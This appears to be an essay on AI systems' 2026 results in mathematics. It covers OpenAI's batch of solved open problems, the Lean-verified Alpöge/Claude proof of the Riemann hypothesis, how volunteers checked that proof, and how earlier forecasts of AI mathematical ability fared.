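On 6 October OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems from across mathematics. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to the internal model that had solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. People chose the problems, but the model generally had to find its own approach, so these results are the best public evidence of what AI can prove without expert guidance.

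*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release within days. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The complete solutions would be about 6% of all the problems the model was given. OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the list of problems used to calculate it.

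Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost about as much, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or between $1,700 and $17,000 per complete solution. A company could afford to repeat the exercise whenever it has a better model.

Only 78 of the results in the October release are counterexamples, which Gowers thought a computer might find by luck. The release therefore shows that AI's successes weren't mostly lucky counterexamples, but not that AI had major new ideas.

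OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, so people still had to check the other 58% by reading them. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but this doesn't show that they prove the right statements. Torres notes that when Buzzard wrote about this in mid-November, many of the results had yet to undergo the standard tests for substituted statements. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't easily check how much help the model had with the rest.

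### How volunteers checked the Riemann proof

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the archive contains 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no explanatory comments. The code proves the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. These functions do for the primes in a sequence such as 3, 7, 11, 15 what the zeta function does for all primes.

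Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a version in prose, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Reading it at a page a minute for eight hours a day would take nearly a year and a half.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof by answering four questions that Buzzard had set out eight days earlier:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
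2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a doctored version? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly this.
4. Is every step valid? Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted the proof. Two of the independent checkers come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof.

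They ran the checkers on a plain export of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the archive couldn't interfere. Maier notes that some of the longest runs had not finished by the morning of 22 November, and that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. But no checker had rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

The remaining runs soon became less important because on 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff, working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all six checkers accepted it within five hours. The shorter proof establishes the same five theorems, so most of the 17 million lines weren't needed.

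Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, also directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide to the argument. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory, which it left unproved. McBurnett lists other attempts to explain the proof, including a 73-page account that states which steps it assumes without proof. AI did much of the drafting in these projects, and people decided what needed explaining.

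### The idea behind it

Alpöge says the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of an equation in which only remainders matter, such as the remainders after division by 7. The method is to construct a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution, in the sense that (x − 2)³ is zero three times over at x = 2. A polynomial whose highest power is x¹⁰⁰⁰ has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero ten times over at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Limits like this are strong enough to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for such equations.

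The method doesn't carry over easily to the primes. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge credits Claude with a substitute that uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. The proof applies a long chain of theta lifts, each of which imitates one repetition of a zero.

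Claude also suggested how long the chain should be. To study a weighted count of the primes up to X, it proposed about √X lifts, so a count up to a million would need about a thousand. Under the Riemann hypothesis, this weighted count differs from X by not much more than √X, which may be why Alpöge added, "what else could it be?" He still expected other mathematicians to fall out of their chairs at the suggestion.

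### How much of the proof was Alpöge's?

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that he secretly planned to work on it decades later and tried to learn every tool he might need. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline for the proof itself begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced about "Stepanov determinants" and ends on 16 November with the generalised hypothesis.

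Alpöge says he supplied the plan of combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it. In his words, Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude astonished him dozens of times and that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objected on 22 November to claims that AI had solved the problem alone. As far as he could tell, current AI could not have done so. An exceptional mathematician had guided it for months, and both had relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which many people had spent years building. He quoted Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques or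 concepts.

Others emphasise the model's role. Singal (2026) points out in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Alpöge himself gave more credit to Claude. Yates thinks this may be mathematics' equivalent of "Move 37", the move no expert had expected from a computer in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

Marcus is right that the proof was a collaboration, but that doesn't show that AI couldn't have found it alone. Better evidence for his view is Anthropic's attempt in August, which set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis with almost no guidance and produced a weaker theorem about the zeta function's zeros. But that search lasted only days and came before OpenAI's October result, which Alpöge lists as the start of his own progress. Marcus's remark about new techniques is less convincing, because Alpöge's note had already described the chain of theta lifts.

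The case for crediting Claude depends heavily on Alpöge's word. Mathematicians usually have an incentive to claim credit, so they are more believable when they give it away. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, and Torres reports that he discussed the announcement's timing with the company's leaders. Maier says that Alpöge addresses this in his note and calls the cynical interpretation false.

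Gowers's idea of hint length helps explain how both sides could be largely right. Telling Claude which two ideas to combine, and where, might take only a few sentences. But if those sentences carried 20 bits of information, they would have cut the remaining search by a factor of about a million. So Alpöge could have made the proof possible while Claude did most of the difficult mathematics.

One could test whether Claude needed him by running the same model many times without expert guidance, with the same computing budget and everything that was public on 6 October. The version used would need to have finished training before the proof appeared. If every run failed, the Riemann hypothesis would be a counterexample to Koberda and Kontorovich's Solved Axiom, which claims that AI alone can solve anything a human and AI can solve together.

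Marcus also compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. Buckmaster had made the same comparison about Navier–Stokes: "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (quoted in De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Marcus is mainly concerned with whether AI's success at mathematics will carry over to medicine or business. It may not, but AI could still surpass humans at mathematics, just as Deep Blue beat the best human at chess.

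### Matrix multiplication and exotic spheres

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly. The school method takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes a number of operations proportional to about n^2.81, and over the following decades people reduced the exponent to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

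In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two n × n matrices in roughly n^(9/4), or n^2.25, steps. In November, it published an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Andreas Maier covers both in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the school method takes a trillion steps, the best earlier method about three billion and the new one a billion. Outside researchers have re-proved that the faster method works, and OpenAI has a formal proof of the exponent in Lean.

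The November proof is the more surprising of the two because it shows that no faster method exists. This requires ruling out every possible faster method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas showing that a fast method exists only requires finding one.

OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, on 4 December, also had to rule out infinitely many possibilities. Two spaces match continuously if their points can be paired up without tearing, and smoothly if the pairing doesn't create creases either. In 1956 John Milnor discovered a seven-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Mathematicians call such a space an exotic sphere, and for decades nobody could find one in four dimensions or prove that there weren't any.

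GeekRadar reports that OpenAI's internal model constructed four-dimensional exotic spheres, in work that fills six papers, and that the main result has a Lean proof. A computer could not have found this counterexample by lucky trial and error. People already had plenty of candidates, and the difficulty was proving that no smooth pairing with the ordinary sphere exists.

### What AI hasn't solved

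Three and a half of the Millennium problems were still open in late November. The half is the part of the Yang–Mills problem about the "mass gap", the claim that the particles in certain quantum theories can't be arbitrarily light. OpenAI had published partial results on two of the others, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about elliptic curves, which have equations like y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at this point meets it again where x is 129/100, which gives another solution in fractions. Repeating this kind of construction produces infinitely many solutions from the first one. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to produce infinite families like this. For y² = x³ − 2, the rank is one.

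Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November 2026, people using AI found curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) notes that they used a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The searches were still very productive, since the record had risen by only one in the 18 years before 2024. But no single curve, however high its rank, can show that there is no limit. Proving there is no limit probably requires a different kind of idea, which neither people nor AI have found so far.

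### Failures that nobody reports

Companies choose which results to announce, which can make a system look much more reliable than it is. If a company tries 100 famous problems and has a 3% chance of solving each, it has about a 95% chance of solving at least one. The public would hear about the success but not the failed attempts, as if the company had tried only one problem and solved it.

Where the number of attempts is public, the success rate on open problems is low:

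| System | Problems | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of four in First Proof | Solved but unpublished | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI's internal model | Open problems in many fields | About 4,000 | About 234 completely | 6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős's open problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Aletheia | Erdős's problems | 700 | 4 by itself | 0.6% |

These rates can't be used to compare the systems, because the problems differ so much. First Proof's problems all had short proofs, while some of the open problems may have no proof that anyone could write down. Even a system that solved every solvable problem on a list of open problems would fail on the rest, and we don't know how many those are.

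Selective reporting matters more for some definitions of "surpass" than for others. It can't make a correct proof wrong, so it doesn't reduce the number of new theorems AI has proved. But Hilton's definition requires a system to solve everything a mathematician could solve within ten years, and a list of successes can't show that. A company could provide much better evidence by publishing its list of problems before attempting them, then reporting the cost of each attempt and how much people helped.

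Mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts either, so there is no human success rate on open problems to compare with AI's. One large human failure became public in November, when Alpöge's announcement led Ravi Vakil of Stanford to release Alessandro Masullo's attempted proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis a year earlier than planned. Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

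## How earlier forecasts fared

Jacobs predicted that AI would overtake people "in the near future" but gave no date to check. People have been making similar predictions since 1958, many with dates or probabilities. How those predictions fared helps show what kind of evidence is useful for predicting timing, and whether Jacobs had any.

### Predictions before 2023

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. According to Boston Review, they also expected computers to match people at chess and music by then. They had reason to be hopeful, because their program, the Logic Theorist, had already proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic. But computers didn't match the best human chess players until 1997, 29 years after the deadline.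 The theorem came 28 years late if EQP's 1996 solution of the Robbins problem was important enough to count, and otherwise 58 years late, with the unit distance disproof in 2026.

Mathematicians have also been too optimistic about how quickly other mathematicians would make progress. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations in which only remainders matter. Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that, as he understands the history, people then expected a proof of the original hypothesis to follow soon. The original hypothesis is still unproved about 80 years later.

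In 2019 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, predicted a superhuman AI mathematician by 2029. Language models could barely count at the time. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, quotes what the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that year about GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4. Alexander correctly guessed that GPT-2 couldn't add 4,008 and 2,006, but that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power could. His forecast gave an amount of computing power instead of a year, but anyone who knew how fast companies were scaling up their models could have turned it into a date.

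In November 2021, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their estimates of the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to the AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI. Neither forecaster had expected this, but Yudkowsky's forecast was better because he had considered it at least twice as likely as Christiano had.

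### Bets and forecasts in 2025

One of the most accurate forecasts was a speculative scenario that L Rudolf L published in February 2025. A reader quotes it in the comments on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. In the scenario, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI, using a huge amount of computing to search through possible proofs. L Rudolf L was right about the date and the amount of computing but wrong about the company, which was OpenAI.

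Litt was more doubtful. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by March 2030. Under the terms given in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to work without detailed guidance, at a computing cost of no more than $100,000 per paper, and Litt would be the judge. Litt stood to win $250 or lose $750, so the bet was worthwhile for him only if he thought Besiroglu's chance of winning was below 25%.

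Litt told Epoch AI some months later that his estimate was still around 25%, or a little higher, and that he based it "primarily" on "vibes". By April 2026, people betting play money on the website Manifold put Besiroglu's chance of winning at 63%. Be Giant reports that Litt conceded in August, just after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results. He was still forecasting the outcome, since no AI paper had met the bet's terms yet.

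Litt's predictions about famous problems fared worse. Willison records that when AI reached Olympiad gold-medal standard in July 2025, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". The proof came 16 months later. His answer may still have been right given the evidence he had, because Olympiad problems take a contestant an hour or two, and he allowed that the remaining obstacles might soon disappear. But in the Epoch AI interview he predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problems by itself within ten years, and OpenAI's agents proved the Navier–Stokes result less than a year later.

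Jacob Hilton thought in 2025 that vastly superhuman mathematical AI was a serious possibility within four to eight years (2029 to 2033). A year later he said he had, if anything, underestimated the pace. It is too early to score his forecast, because no system has met his demanding definition in a public test. One of his readers offered to bet on superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026, at a probability of at least 50%. The offer didn't define "superhuman", and the result of the bet would depend on that definition.

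### What an expert panel expected

The fullest record of specialists' expectations is LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). For this survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The public and 58 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers.

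Many of the more doubtful respondents pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/25),

where e is about 2.718. From September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. These are almost exactly the experts' figures, though that may be a coincidence.

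The calculation depends on when one starts counting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prize, with an average age of roughly 100 years. Seven problems at 100 years each make 700 years of waiting for one solution. At that rate, one of the remaining six would be solved about every 117 years, and the chance of a solution by the end of 2030 falls to about 4%.

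Mayland's own forecasts were 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He was influenced most by a January 2025 statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended.

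Mayland's 2% for 2027 had little to do with AI, because the survey counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 therefore can't count before September 2028, and people who gave low odds for 2027 will score well even if they thought AI was far from solving such a problem. MathWorld reports that the Clay Institute has called Navier–Stokes "apparently" settled but still lists it as active.

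If the institute accepts the proof by the end of 2030, we can score the forecasts for that date. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Mayland's 40% would score (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36, and the experts' 20% would score 0.64.

### The Riemann hypothesis, a week before the proof

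Yudkowsky said after the proof that forecasters had still expected it in 2035 one week earlier. This was true on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the central estimate for the hypothesis was 2035 a few days before the announcement, according to Häggström. Mowshowitz reproduces the Metaculus forecast from just before the proof and notes that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He warns that many forecasters don't update their answers often, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

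Forecasts made in 2025 were later still. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the probability at 38%. Only 21 forecasters had answered a related question at that time, and they expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in December 2059.

These were different questions with different participants, so the change from 2059 to 2035 is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests a mistake forecasters can learn from. If they have good reason to expect that they will move a date earlier again next month, they should move it now. A good estimate of a date should drift slightly later while nothing happens, because each uneventful month rules out some of the earliest possible dates.

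Other forecasts were no better. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance to another Millennium problem falling by the end of 2026. Terence Tao suggested 2050 as the date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about a month before it was proved. In April 2026, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%. That will count as a good forecast, but only because the proof came from someone at Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

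Claude also forecast badly in an exchange that Mowshowitz describes. Asked for the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later identified its biggest mistake as ignoring that people are more likely to ask about such a success if it has already happened.

Metaculus forecasters gave a 58% chance in *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which had closed by early 2025. In November 2025, the platform's forecasters put the chance of another problem being solved before October 2028 at only about 25%, in answer to a question about when the next solution would come. The two questions had different wording and participants. Still, such a large gap is a reason not to treat any single figure from a platform as what forecasters in general believe.

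### Extending trends and arguing from principle

Some forecasters extend a trend, such as rising scores on mathematics tests. Others argue from the nature of minds or mathematics, claiming, for example, that a problem needs a kind of idea machines can't have.

| Forecast | Main grounds | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958: an important new theorem within ten years | Their program's early success | At least 28 years late |
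| Litt, March 2025: at most a 25% chance of *Annals*-quality AI papers by 2030 | AI lacked skills that research needs | Litt conceded in August 2026 |
| Hilton, 2025: vastly superhuman AI plausible by 2029–2033 | Rapid progress and checkable answers | Still open |
| Gowers, May 2026: AI should soon solve many problems that nobody can call easy | No obvious sign that AI searches less efficiently than people | Came true within months |
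| Tao, October 2026: the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 | He had said it probably needed new mathematics or a new connection between fields | Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026 |

The explanations LEAP collected show the same division. Respondents who gave high probabilities often cited Olympiad gold medals and rising FrontierMath scores. Those who gave low probabilities often said that the Millennium problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs or that AI needed an entirely new design. One specialist wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do such creative work at all. The respondents who relied on trends were closer to the truth.

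That doesn't make trends reliable in general, since Simon and Newell were also generalising from recent progress. Of the five predictions that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which probably makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are. But LEAP's respondents made their forecasts just before progress sped up, so the people who extended trends look better, and the doubters worse, than they would if AI had stalled in late 2025.

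Trends are most useful for forecasting when the forecaster knows how far they have to go. Litt says that computational number theorists predict reasonably accurately what year a problem will be solved if it only needs a big enough calculation. Suppose a search needs 1,000 times more computing than anyone can afford today, and the affordable amount doubles every two years. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the search should be affordable in 20 years. Nobody could make such a forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew what a proof would require.

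Forecasters may therefore have misjudged the problem as well as AI. Häggström considers it mostly "cope" to suggest that the Riemann hypothesis was just easier than people thought. Mathematicians can't rule this out for a single problem until they understand the proof, but it becomes harder to believe with each unrelated problem that AI solves. By early December, the solved problems included Navier–Stokes, the exponent of matrix multiplication and the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

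Arguments from principle can also favour AI. Many of LEAP's more optimistic respondents stressed that mathematics is easy to check, and Hilton relied on this too. But ease of checking doesn't imply a date, and Hilton based his estimate of four to eight years on how fast AI had been improving.

### Where Jacobs's timing came from

Of Jacobs's five premises, only the arrival of language models was new when he wrote. The other four were as true in 1958 as in 2023, and the rules of proof were already exact enough for the Logic Theorist to apply them. Simon and Newell could have used those four premises to argue that computers would soon be better than people at mathematics, and they would have been wrong for more than half a century.

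Jacobs's view of human minds made no difference to the timing of his forecast. If he had believed that evolution made people rather good at mathematics, GPT-4 would have been just as new and impressive, and he would have had the same reason to expect machines to improve soon.

GPT-4 was good evidence that something had changed, and Jacobs drew a better conclusion from it than most. The unit distance disproof came 29 months after his post, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 35 months after it. Many forecasters in 2025 had seen far more of AI's progress and still expected results like these to take decades. But Jacobs had seen only one promising model, which isn't enough to measure a rate of improvement.

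The premises about human minds might predict the speed of AI's progress rather than a date. If even the best human mathematicians are not very good, AI should pass quickly from beginner to expert level. In chess that took about 30 years. In mathematics, AI went from struggling with primary-school problems to proving the Riemann hypothesis, with expert help, in about five. This fits Jacobs's view that the human standard is low, but companies also spent vastly more on AI in the 2020s than anyone ever spent on chess programs. Without accounting for that spending, the speed of the change is weak evidence about human ability.

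### Forecasts for what remains

In response to the Riemann proof, bettors on real-money prediction markets raised their estimated chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week, according to Mowshowitz. A year earlier, the small group forecasting on Metaculus had expected an answer in 2072.

Mowshowitz thinks the old figure was too low and the new one an overreaction. Traders were even giving a 16% chance of a verified answer before the end of 2026, then 37 days away. He also thinks their odds for 2029 and later are too low. One reason for caution about P versus NP is that theorists have proved that several broad families of known methods can't settle it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that AI can combine difficult existing ideas, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will find a method outside those families.

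The main assessment of the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is Litt's opinion, from before the breakthroughs of 2026, that nobody had any real ideas about them. The Metaculus group estimated 2052 for Yang–Mills, but that estimate dates from the same time as its 2059 estimate for the Riemann hypothesis and probably deserves no more trust.

Jacob Tsimerman's prediction that AI will move into theory-building within a few years will be much harder to score than a forecast about a theorem. Even if AI introduces an important definition in 2028, mathematicians might not recognise its importance until the 2030s.
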